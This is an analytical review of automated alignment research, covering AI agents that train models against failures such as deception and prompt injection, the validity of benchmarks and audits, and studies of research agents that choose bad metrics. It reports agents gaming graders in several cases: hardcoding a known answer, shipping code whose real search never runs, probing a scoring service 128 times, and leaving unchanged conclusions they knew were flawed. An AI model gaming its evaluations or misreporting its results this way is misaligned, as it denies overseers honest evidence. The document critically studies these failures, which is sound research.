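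People set every part of this definition. The researchers built three tasks with known answers (choosing the better of two chat replies, checking maths solutions and checking code), kept the correct labels where the agents couldn't read them, and tried to remove shortcuts. In the coding data, for instance, they balanced right and wrong solutions at every difficulty level so that a model couldn't guess the label from the difficulty. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 decided only how to train the student. They reached a PGR of 0.97 on the chat task in five days, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning four existing methods.

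The agents could submit predictions any number of times and saw the score each time, so part of the 0.97 may come from picking the best of many attempts. Results on other data are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives the best method's PGR as 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on coding.

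The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system and chat helpfulness data. The improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. In the shorter of the two accounts, this was the agents' most effective method, but in the technical report Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. If the technical report is right, the production trial is weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

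When people picked the problem, they also judged that PGR would be evidence about people supervising smarter systems. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem with "a single, objective measure of success", and that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from ideas and experiments to designing evaluations. Their agents didn't design any evaluations, so the study can't show whether people could competently approve ones that agents write.

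### Ten alignment failures

Deception and sycophancy have no answer key of this kind, so the later study used existing benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten alignment failures, for up to 48 hours each. Each method the agents proposed was used to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. People chose the failures, the three to five scored benchmarks for each, and the rule for combining the scores. The agents knew which benchmarks would be scored but never saw the test questions.

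For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is 1, so a model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The formula is the same as for PGR, with a perfect score in place of the ceiling. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three fractions. Fractions of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.43, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. If the model doesn't improve on one of the benchmarks, the overall score is zero, so an agent can't win by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring another.

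| Failure | Behaviour that the study penalises | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating, under pressure, what the model knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in data or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group drive the content | 60% |
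| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's belief instead of holding to the truth | 26% |

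The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures these people worked on. The people couldn't see results and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. In both studies, some agents tried to raise their scores in ways the rules forbade, and the researchers disqualified the attempts they detected.

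The overall percentages hide large differences between benchmarks. On sycophancy, the winning method closed 67.7% of the gap on a benchmark that tests whether a model's feedback on a text changes with the user's opinion of it. It closed 33.3% on another, which draws on an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The geometric mean of 26% implies that it closed only about 8% on the third, which tests whether a model changes a factual answer to suit what the user believes. This third benchmark is the closest to the study's definition of sycophancy. The geometric mean at least reflects the weak result more than an ordinary average would, which would have been about 36%.

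Each failure also had a held-out test, hidden from the agents, to show whether a gain carries over. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten held-out tests. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. But people decided how far the held-out test should differ from the scored ones. It had to use new material while testing the same mechanism, and Chen and colleagues count lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms. Success on the held-out deception test is therefore not evidence that the model will refuse an instruction to lie. For power seeking, the held-out test uses more games from a benchmark that the agents were already optimising for.

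### How people admitted a benchmark

Before adding a benchmark to the study, the researchers read about 25 of its raw examples and 25 model responses. They admitted it only if it met their criteria for label correctness, distinctiveness, behavioural validity and runtime.

Behavioural validity bears most directly on whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. The researchers checked that the responses showed the target behaviour and that the model hadn't misunderstood the test. This check would catch, for example, a deception test on which a small model gives false answers because it misreads the questions. Correct labels also matter, because a faulty answer key can make an honest answer count as a lie, but a benchmark with perfect labels can still measure the wrong thing.

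The distinctiveness criterion is meant to keep a set of benchmarks from measuring one construct several times. It is a weak requirement, because a benchmark has to differ from the others in only one respect, which can be its domain, how its data was produced, its scorer or the type of interaction. All three scored deception tests are parts of MASK, so a gap in MASK's definition of lying affects each of them. To tell whether the 82% is a gain in honesty, a reader would also need the trained model's rate of evasions, which MASK doesn't count as lies.

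The runtime criterion required each evaluation to finish in roughly 30 minutes. Its purpose was purely practical, but it can still affect validity, because the researchers sometimes met the limit by using a subset of the questions or replacing the original judge. They say they checked that a replacement judge reproduced the original grading.

This is a real human check, and it covers the layers that a reviewer can inspect by reading. But a sample of 25 can easily miss a flaw that affects a few percent of cases. None of the four criteria requires evidence that a good score predicts good behaviour elsewhere, which is a large part of what someone would want to know before approving a benchmark as a measure of deception.

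### What an objective benchmark decides

Bowkis and colleagues warn that flawed human judgement lets errors through when agents do research that is hard to supervise. Chen and colleagues reply that in their study "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". This is correct about one step, the testing of methods once the benchmarks were in place. Every method faced the same tests, and an agent couldn't win by describing a weak method persuasively, so it wasn't under pressure to please a reviewer each time it proposed something.

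But people had already decided what would count as a fix. They chose the benchmarks after reading small samples, chose the held-out tests, and wrote the rules for excluding methods with side effects. The same paper recommends that a person choose or build the benchmarks and that agents look for methods. A mistaken human judgement can still produce a wrong verdict under this arrangement. The word "objective" also fits some of the scorers only loosely, because they are language models grading free text.

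The study's side experiments show how much the results depend on the choice of benchmarks. One team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the held-out one. On the two other tests in the usual set, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on one of them. Judged by the held-out benchmark alone, the method would have looked like a general fix. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents should optimise as many benchmarks as possible, which seems right. The result also means that a person who approves benchmarks one at a time may not discover that the set is too narrow.

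Other teams each optimised for one jailbreak benchmark, and their gains almost disappeared on three tests they hadn't seen. A separate rule excluded methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark, the methods that broke this rule closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods that passed, so the benchmark score alone would have favoured models that refused too much. Calling the measurement "objective" overlooks the judgement of the people who anticipated this problem and added a rule against it.

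### The capability check

An agent could also make a model score better on safety by making it worse at other tasks. To prevent this, the researchers tested each trained model on 300 general knowledge questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of whether a model follows checkable instructions. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests fell entirely below the untrained model's interval.

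Instruction-following scores fell for the winning methods on all ten failures. On five of them (prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination), scores fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points. All of the methods passed the instruction-following check, because at these sample sizes a method fails only when its score drops by more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

A hypothetical baseline shows how the sample size produces a limit of this size. If the untrained model follows the instructions in 70% of 200 prompts, the 95% interval extends about 6 points to either side. The trained model's interval is about as wide, so the two intervals stop overlapping only when the score has dropped by about 13 points. With 100 prompts, the drop would have to reach about 19 points, and with 1,000 prompts about 6. A laboratory that tests fewer prompts can therefore more easily report that a method passed.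 The sample size determines how much instruction-following may be given up for a safer model, without anyone having to decide.

Requiring two intervals not to overlap is also a lenient test. With the same invented baseline, a standard test of the difference between two scores would flag a drop of about 9 points, so some of the drops that passed may well have been statistically significant. The pattern across failures is stronger evidence. If training had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. Some runs started from the same base model, so they weren't fully independent, but chance is still a poor explanation. A check applied to one method at a time can't detect such a pattern.

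A plausible reason for this drawback is that training a model to hold its position under pressure can also teach it to disregard ordinary instructions about format. The agent that found the best deception method warned of this in the description it wrote before training and included examples meant to prevent it.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". The claim is stronger in the more prominent summaries. The abstract describes the agents as optimising safety "while preserving general capability", though their web version softens this to "largely preserving". Anthropic's summary of the study says the fixes improved the target benchmarks "without degrading capabilities".

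The check can show only that a method didn't cause a very large loss on three tests, but a reader of the summary would conclude that there was no loss. The person who approved the check as protection against collapse might have rejected it as evidence that the fixes caused no loss, so the approval doesn't extend to the summary's claim. The appendix discloses the drops, but a reader who doesn't see them there won't notice the difference.

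### Audits in which AI invents the scenarios

The August study also used Petri, which Anthropic describes as an open-source tool for exploring a model's behaviour through varied conversations with simulated users and tools. One model, the auditor, holds the conversation, and a judge model scores it. For each failure, Chen and colleagues gave the auditor an instruction and the judge a rubric from 1 to 10, where higher is worse. On jailbreaks, for example, a clear refusal scores 1 and concrete help with a harmful request scores 8 to 10. The auditor has to invent a new scenario instead of using a known template. The final score reflects the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation.

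People define the failure and the marks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the test cases and does the scoring. The description of the set-up includes no comparison between the model's marks and a person's, so it is unclear whether the scenarios were convincing and whether the AI judge would recognise, say, a misleading omission as dishonest.

The audits are still a useful check on the benchmarks, because the agents working on single failures hadn't optimised against the audits. The trained models scored as safer than the untrained ones on almost every failure. For deception and prompt injection, the researchers also audited methods from different parts of the benchmark ranking.

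| Method's place in the benchmark ranking | Deception audit (lower is safer) | Prompt-injection audit (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement in the audit came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking, with little or none from the middle to the top. On deception, the lowest-ranked method slightly improved the benchmark score, but the model it produced did significantly worse in the audit than the untrained model. A small gain on the benchmarks therefore isn't reliable evidence of a safer model. The comparison covers only four methods for each of two failures, and Chen and colleagues say that it can't distinguish a real plateau from slow improvement. Even so, someone approving a benchmark should ask for this sort of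 evidence, since it shows over what range of scores the benchmark agrees with a different test.

### When the audit becomes the target

In another part of the study, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix alignment failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. The agent optimised the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent measure. In around 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

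Anthropic describes the winning solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, because it needed so few training examples. The comparison is hard to interpret because the agent chose its training data for their effect on this particular audit, whereas production training presumably has to achieve many things the audit doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues say the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

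The phrase "safety gap closed" also has a different meaning here. The appendix on these joint runs, which the researchers repeated on two large open models, explains that several dimensions were already close to safe before training. Under the original formula, a failure to improve any one of them would have reduced the total to zero. The researchers therefore took the geometric mean only over the dimensions that improved, and multiplied it by the share of dimensions that did:

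score = (number of dimensions improved / 10) × geometric mean of their closed fractions

A method that closes half the gap on one dimension and does nothing for the other nine scores 5%. Closing 20% of the gap on all ten scores 20%, as does closing 40% on only five. The new formula is reasonable and the paper explains why it was chosen, but the results aren't comparable with the percentages for single failures. The dimensions also differ. The main text describes the run as covering the study's ten failures, but the appendix's list includes self-harm, child safety and emotional reliance, and omits prompt injection, power seeking and reward hacking.

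In one of the open-model runs, on GLM-4-32B, the researchers rejected the highest-scoring method under the rule against needless refusals, because the model had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. That method closed 48.0% of the gap, while the best method that passed closed 21.6%. On a refusal scale from 1 to 10, the rejected model averaged 1.87, compared with about 1.01 before training. This rule also compares confidence intervals, but each audit contained 548 conversations and the scores varied little, so it caught a fairly small change, whereas a 12-point drop passed the capability check. Someone approving both rules would need to know how large a change each can detect, because their pass conditions are worded almost the same.

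### A3 and the tests an agent writes for itself

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a system in which agents write more of the definition. The system starts from a single example of a model behaving badly. It proposes hypotheses about what provokes the behaviour and writes 20 harmful and 20 harmless queries for each. It then trains the model on some of this material and tests it on the rest. The test set includes "out-of-distribution" hypotheses, which the agent sets aside because it considers them different from the ones used in training.

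People chose the three problems to fix (sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak), described the intended behaviour and set the thresholds. They wanted unsafe answers on fewer than 5% of harmful queries, a loss of no more than 1% on capability benchmarks, and as few needless refusals as possible. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers, and Zhang and colleagues give no figure for how often it agreed with a person. The judge's instructions included whether each query was unsafe and what sort of answer to expect, which made the marking easier. But if the agent had mislabelled a query, the judge would probably repeat the mistake.

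The researchers compared the results with outside benchmarks. On A3's own out-of-distribution sycophancy test, the trained model failed 5.3% of the time. On an existing sycophancy benchmark, training lowered the model's score from 68% to 42% (lower is better). The tests differ, so the rates needn't match, and the drop on the outside benchmark is good evidence that the training did more than prepare the model for A3's own questions. But a reviewer who saw only the 5.3% would think the problem was nearly solved. Reviewers therefore have a strong reason to ask for at least one result on a test the agent didn't write, even when the agent has labelled part of its own test "out-of-distribution".

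### Bloom and its comparison with human marks

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports more direct human validation than the other studies. A researcher using Bloom writes a description of a behaviour and may add example transcripts. AI agents then interpret the description, invent scenarios, hold the conversations and score them from 1 to 10. The main result is usually the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

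The researchers tested the judge by marking 40 transcripts by hand and comparing their marks with those of 11 models. They used Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two judges rank the same items, with 1 meaning identical rankings. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. These figures are encouraging, but the transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with three or four transcripts each on average, too few to establish that the judge is reliable for any particular behaviour. Gupta and colleagues also note that they had refined the judge's instructions by looking at these two models' mistakes.

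A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee the right percentage either. If a judge scored every transcript exactly one point lower than a person did, the correlation would be perfect, but every transcript the person marked 7 would fall below the threshold. The researchers partly addressed this by grouping the marks into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently in the low and high groups, where agreement matters most for a threshold.

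The researchers also tested Bloom on models with hidden instructions to show one of ten odd behaviours. For nine of the behaviours, Bloom clearly distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary version of the same model. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. This is evidence that Bloom's measurements are valid, though only for planted behaviours.

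Bloom's result depends on which models run the test, even when the description stays the same. When GPT-5 held the conversations, the altered and ordinary models differed by about 1 point on one trait, compared with about 6 points when the other models tried held them. The choice of model also affected how politically slanted the questions were in a test of political bias. A person who approves only the written description has therefore not approved the measurement Bloom will produce. Gupta and colleagues recommend that users always report the full configuration alongside the result.

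A lower score may also hide a change in the kind of answer. In a test of whether models favour themselves when choosing between options, more reasoning reduced the measured bias of Claude Sonnet 4 because the model more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it chose more evenly. Declining might be the better response, but it doesn't help someone who needs an impartial choice from the model.

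Of the procedures in these reports, the one Bloom recommends comes closest to having a person approve a measurement that AI has proposed. The user generates a few sample evaluations, checks whether they capture the intended behaviour, and revises the configuration before running the test at scale. The 40 transcripts test only whether the judge marks conversations as people do, so they don't show whether a user checking the samples would notice that the scenarios measure something other than the intended behaviour.

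## Audits of AI-run studies and the metrics they swap

In most of the laboratory reports, people had set the benchmarks before the agents started work. Other researchers have examined agents that plan a whole study, including how to measure the result. Most of this research covers other sciences or commercial machine learning, so it is better evidence about the kinds of mistakes agents make than about how often they make them in alignment research.

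### One hundred research tasks

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on AutoResearchEval, a collection of 100 tasks drawn from published papers in seven scientific fields. A typical task describes what researchers believed before the source paper appeared and what remained unexplained, but leaves out the paper's claims and conclusion. Working without human help, the agent has up to four hours to form a hypothesis, search for evidence, run computations, interpret the results, write a report and review its own work.

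Eight set-ups, each pairing a language model with a scaffold, attempted every task once, producing 800 complete runs that averaged 92 steps. Six of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, ran in Claude Code. GPT-5 Mini ran in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Gemini CLI.

Experts read complete runs without a checklist, wrote down whatever went wrong, and grouped the failures until further reading turned up nothing new. They ended with 45 patterns, ranging from invented citations to crashes. An AI judge built on Claude Opus 5 then searched all 800 runs, counting each pattern at most once per run, and recorded 12,712 failures, or about 16 per run. Only 7.9% of the failures were engineering faults. In the most common pattern, found in 660 runs, the agent identified a severe flaw in its own work but delivered the conclusion unchanged.

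### What the 68.1% counts

Fei and colleagues report that the judge found agents "substituting a metric the agent can hit for the one the task requires" in 545 of the 800 runs (68.1%). The percentage excludes another 35 runs in which the judge raised the failure with reservations. Stronger models did little better than weaker ones. The judge found the failure in 64 to 74 of the 100 runs for each set-up, with Opus 4.8 at 64.

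However, the appendix defines the pattern more broadly, as selecting metrics "that fail to reflect the true research objective". An agent can do that by choosing a poor metric when nobody has specified one.

In the paper's example, Claude Sonnet 5 investigated digital technology in small and medium-sized British firms. It measured the gap in adoption between firms in neighbouring size classes, which was 24 percentage points, and added a rank correlation and a significance test. But it was judged on root-mean-square error, which measures how far a model's predictions fall from the true values, and it had made no predictions. The agent did the analysis competently and corrected a wrong assumption about sample sizes, but the result couldn't answer the intended question. Fei and colleagues trace the mistake to the planning stage.

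The agent probably never saw that question in full. On the 70 open-ended tasks, agents receive the background and the unresolved problem but not the quantity the original researchers measured, and this seems to be one of those tasks. GLM-5.2, given the same task, also studied technology adoption and never mentioned prediction, which suggests that the task description led agents toward that topic. A human researcher might well have made the same choice.

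This run is therefore a change of question, where the metric measures something that doesn't answer the study's original question. It isn't clearly a metric substitution, because the agent didn't avoid a harder metric that it had been asked to use. The paper doesn't divide the 545 runs between these two problems, so the 68.1% is best read as the share of runs in which an AI judge thought the metric didn't fit the research's purpose.

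The judge's instructions also required it to describe 25 to 40 separate issues in an ordinary run, and if an automatic check rejected the analysis, the next attempt had to contain at least five more. These rules make the judge read thoroughly, but they probably also lead it to include some weak issues. A later labelling step offers some protection, because it could leave an issue out of the count if it fitted none of the 45 patterns.

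### Tests that could not fail

The judge found circular validation in 69.0% of the runs. Fei and colleagues define this as evaluating a model on its own synthetic outputs or relying on unintended shortcuts. One task required an agent to learn the behaviour of a chaotic system from noisy observations. GLM-5.2 instead ran the system's standard equations, with the usual constant of 8.0 written into the program. It also wrote a script that estimated the constant from the data as 8.004, but the main program used exactly 8.0 whenever the estimate came close. The error was zero, compared with 0.21 for the published result it had to beat, because the agent was in effect comparing the equations with themselves.

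An alignment agent could do something similar by writing its training examples and its deception test from the same short list of situations, then reporting that deception had disappeared. The score would be accurate, but it would be very weak evidence of how the model behaves in situations that weren't on the list.

In a related pattern, the unfalsifiable hypothesis, the agent designs an experiment that is bound to succeed. This appeared in 44.6% of the runs. Agents on the open-ended tasks were asked to state what result would disprove their hypothesis. In one run, GLM-5.2 claimed that research combining three technologies was an emerging field, not an established one. It would give up this claim only if more than half of the papers in its collection combined all three and shared a mature core. About 0.67% combined all three. The agent had defined the combination so narrowly that no realistic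 result could have disproved the claim.

The agent had named a disproof condition, as instructed, but the condition was useless as a test. An approval form that asks for one would have the same weakness unless the reviewer also asks how likely the disproving result was before the study began. The same question applies to pass thresholds, which an agent can set so low that almost any model would pass.

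### When people supply the metric

The remaining 30 tasks gave agents an explicit target, such as a published result to beat. Some agents raised the score without doing the work it was supposed to measure. Fei and colleagues call this grader-fitting. In one task, the agent had to learn from training data how to solve several equations. The documentation happened to state the exact solution to one of them, so the agent submitted that formula without reading the training data, and its error was close to zero.

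On a task about correcting errors in quantum computers, another agent submitted a program that returned a stored answer by default. The program contained the required search but ran it only if someone changed a setting. A reviewer skimming the code would see a real method and might not notice that it never ran during scoring. GLM-5.2 was less subtle on a different task, calling the scoring service 128 times to find the cut-off points that gave the highest accuracy on the hidden test data.

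Fei and colleagues conclude that adding a score just creates a new target to game, and that the agent's methods need checking from outside the run. The cases support outside checks, but they don't show that a supplied metric is no better than one the agent chooses. Grader-fitting appears in 81 of the 800 runs. Even if all 81 were among the 240 runs with explicit targets, that would be only about a third of those runs. A poorly chosen metric appears in 545 runs. At most 240 of these had explicit targets, so at least 305 of the 560 open-ended runs (54%) must contain one. This comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks cover different subjects, and Fei and colleagues avoid making it.

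People can also supply the wrong metric, and the agent may not point this out. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which agents ran more than 220 experiments on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system. One part sorts books into a hierarchy of clusters. Its main metric, coherence, measures how similar the books in a cluster are. The agent found it could raise coherence just by allowing more clusters, but the deeper levels then broke up into single books, which made the hierarchy unusable.

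The team limited the number of levels and added a measure of whether the clusters were usable. Across 15 runs and more than 150 experiments, the agent never met the targets for coherence, genre purity and cluster size at the same time, and the team concluded that the conflict between them was structural. The agent kept optimising without checking whether the targets were feasible or whether coherence was the right thing to measure. Chandran and colleagues call this metric fixation and attribute it to the agent treating the metric as "ground truth, not as a design choice". Their headline result for this system is a 2.1-fold improvement on the same coherence metric.

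They don't count metric fixation as a problem in the other system, because it had only one target and so no conflict between targets. But a single target can still be the wrong one, and an agent that never questions its metric wouldn't reveal this. So a laboratory shouldn't take an agent's lack of objections as a sign that the approved definition is working. At Amazon, people had to recognise that the clusters were unusable and change the measurements themselves.

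### Metrics chosen by their place in a list

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether agents choose bad metrics to make themselves look good. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a study from an idea to a finished paper. To keep the systems from relying on remembered material, the researchers invented a task in which a program classifies sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule.

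The researchers first gave each system 20 datasets in random order and asked it to choose four. When Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four on the list 82.4% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly across five difficulty levels until they showed it the best previous score on each dataset. The easiest level then accounted for 47.1% of its choices, up from 18.0%.

For the metric test, the researchers defined two equally reasonable scores, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colours. They corrupted some of the test labels so that one score would be lower than the other. A system that chose metrics to make its results look better would report only the higher score.

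The order of the instructions was the main influence on which scores Agent Laboratory reported. When the shape score came first, it reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which the colour score was more flattering. When the colour score came first, it reported both scores in 17 of 20 runs and only the shape score in the other three, where the shape score was more flattering. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither of the specified scores in 16 of 40 runs, and used alternatives such as its training loss or a metric of its own.

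Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse. Their design makes that finding fairly convincing for these two systems, though ten runs per condition could easily miss a weak preference. The finding also means that a reviewer who looks only for self-serving choices will miss many bad ones, because an arbitrary metric doesn't necessarily improve the reported result. Agent Laboratory chose its metric while planning and kept it for the rest of the study, much like the agent that studied British firms. A reviewer who saw the plan before any experiments ran could have questioned either choice with little effort.

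The systems showed a clearer bias when deciding which experiment to report. The researchers took sets of five experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A sound procedure ignores test scores at this stage, because choosing the highest one inflates the reported result. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results in 49% of 200 trials, up from 0% before it. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

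This kind of selection resembles outcome switching in clinical trials, except that the metric stays the same. The result can overstate how well the method would do on new data even if every number in the final paper is correct and the agent followed the approved definition in full. Approval of a metric therefore has to cover how many attempts the agent may make and how it chooses among them.

### What a final paper leaves out

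Much of this would have been hard to detect from the finished papers. In three runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy, although the researchers had planted enough label errors to limit a legitimate score to about 70% or 80%. It had used only part of the data or made up its own, and it sometimes didn't disclose this in its papers.

Luo and colleagues then measured how much the missing logs and code help an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of four kinds of flaw, they assembled 200 examples, half of them flawed. The auditor was right 51.4% of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes 53.7% and 81.5% for this comparison, perhaps from a later version of the study, but the conclusion is the same.

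The results for misused metrics can replace some of the invented numbers in the earlier calculation of how many approved metrics are flawed.

| Evidence given to the AI auditor | Flawed examples caught | Sound examples wrongly flagged | Flawed share of approved work, if 10% of proposals are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 42% | 44% | 10.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 76% | 29% | 3.6% |

With only the paper, the auditor flagged sound work slightly more often than flawed work, so its approval would be essentially uninformative. The logs and code made its approval useful, but it would still reject 29% of the sound proposals. Because the systems rarely misused metrics in their own work, the researchers inserted cases by hand, and cases that occur naturally may be easier or harder to find.

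Fei and colleagues report a similar comparison using kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Suppose two judges each mark 30% of items as faulty at random. They will agree on 58% of the items, since they both choose "faulty" for 9% and "sound" for 49%. Kappa measures how far their actual agreement goes beyond this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

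If these judges agreed on 79% of the items, kappa would be 0.21/0.42, or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Three experts labelled 50 of the runs and, after five rounds of refining the definitions, agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.85. The AI judge that could inspect code, logs and data agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.75 and found 80.7% of the failures they had marked. A judge that read only the transcript, in a single pass, agreed with them at 0.53 and found 63.5% of the failures.

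Access to more evidence probably explains part of this gap, but the better judge also had a detailed rubric, the reference answers and the ability to run code. Some transcripts are more than four million characters long, which makes them hard to take in at once. Both this comparison and the one by Luo and colleagues tested AI judges, so neither measures how much the same material would help a person. Experiments that give human reviewers audit tools address that more directly.

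The 50 runs also give reason to think the 68.1% may be too high. The published accuracy, precision and recall suggest that the experts marked about 11 patterns per run, whereas the AI judge marked an average of about 16 across all 800 runs. But the 50 runs may simply have been better than average. Fei and colleagues don't report agreement for individual patterns, so the 68.1% can't be corrected for the judge's errors.

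In one run, GPT-5 Mini reported that removing half of a small neural network's connections reduced its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The run's data file listed 1,191.4 picojoules, exactly the figure for the complete network. Someone would need both the report and the data file to notice the discrepancy.

In other cases the report contains the warning, but not where a busy reader would look. An agent comparing methods of forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems reported in its abstract that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. The neural network had barely learned anything, and the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its review section but left the abstract unchanged. In 82.5% of the runs, agents failed to act on severe flaws they had identified, so a person with little time might benefit from reading the agent's criticism of its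 own work before the abstract.

### Agents that reported negative results

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a different kind of failure. They took the central questions of two AI papers that weren't yet public, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the original authors to review the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, further credits for experiments and access to the web. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

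Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring problems. The agents misjudged what counts as publishable research, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their designs, failed to abandon dead ends, used their time and money poorly, and drifted from their instructions. None of the five is gaming or replacing a metric. The agents also gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, reported evidence against their own hypotheses, and added caveats when AI reviewers criticised the work, which suggests that they don't always make the most impressive claim they can.

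But they still measured badly, testing their hypotheses on small datasets that were hand-picked or synthetic and then presenting weak negative results as substantive findings. An invalid measurement can therefore make a method look worse than it is, as well as better. If an alignment agent wrongly reports that a promising safety method doesn't work, people may drop the method, and a reviewer watching for exaggerated success may not question the result.

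| Study | Tasks | Runs | Models | Who judged the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | 100 tasks from seven sciences | 800 | Eight, including Claude Opus 4.8 | AI judge, compared with experts on 50 runs |
| Luo and colleagues | Invented classification task | Up to 1,000 per condition | Two systems using 2025 models | The researchers, with an AI auditor for one test |
| Chandran and colleagues | Book recommendation | More than 220 experiments | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in one system | The team that ran the systems |
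| Kirgis and colleagues | Two unpublished AI research questions | Two, plus one repeat | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol in the repeat | Authors of the original papers |

The findings conflict less than they seem to. Opus 4.8 was used in both of the larger-scope studies of open research, and the judge used by Fei and colleagues found a poorly chosen metric in 64 of Opus 4.8's 100 runs. At that rate, two independent runs would both avoid the problem about 13% of the time. The agents in the two case studies also had days instead of hours and no fixed score to raise, and their reviewers didn't have to list a minimum number of faults. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and got similar results, which makes it less likely that the failures came from one model's set-up. Three runs are still too few to establish how often agents choose bad metrics.

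None of these rates is a safe estimate for alignment research. Poor choices might be more common there, because researchers haven't agreed on what quantity to measure for constructs such as deception. But they might be less common where people give agents existing benchmarks, as in Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures.

The two rejections are an encouraging sign for human review, but the reviewers were unusually well prepared. They had spent months on the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. When a laboratory's agent proposes a new measure of deception, the laboratory will seldom have a reviewer who has already done the same study.

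## Experiments with people who judge AI suggestions and AI-written research

A reviewer who hasn't already done the same study still has to know what a good measurement would look like, judge the agent's proposal instead of just adopting it, and find mistakes in the agent's work. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, with people who were labelling text, reading mammograms or checking a paper for errors. The weaknesses these people showed could easily affect someone approving a measure of deception, though none of them were doing that task.

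### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for how people's evaluation criteria change as they grade actual outputs. The team noticed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps software developers write automatic tests for a language model's output.

EvalGen works much like an agent that proposes an operational definition. A language model reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria in plain English, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. The model then writes several candidate tests for each criterion, as code or as instructions for a judge model. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the tests that best match those marks.

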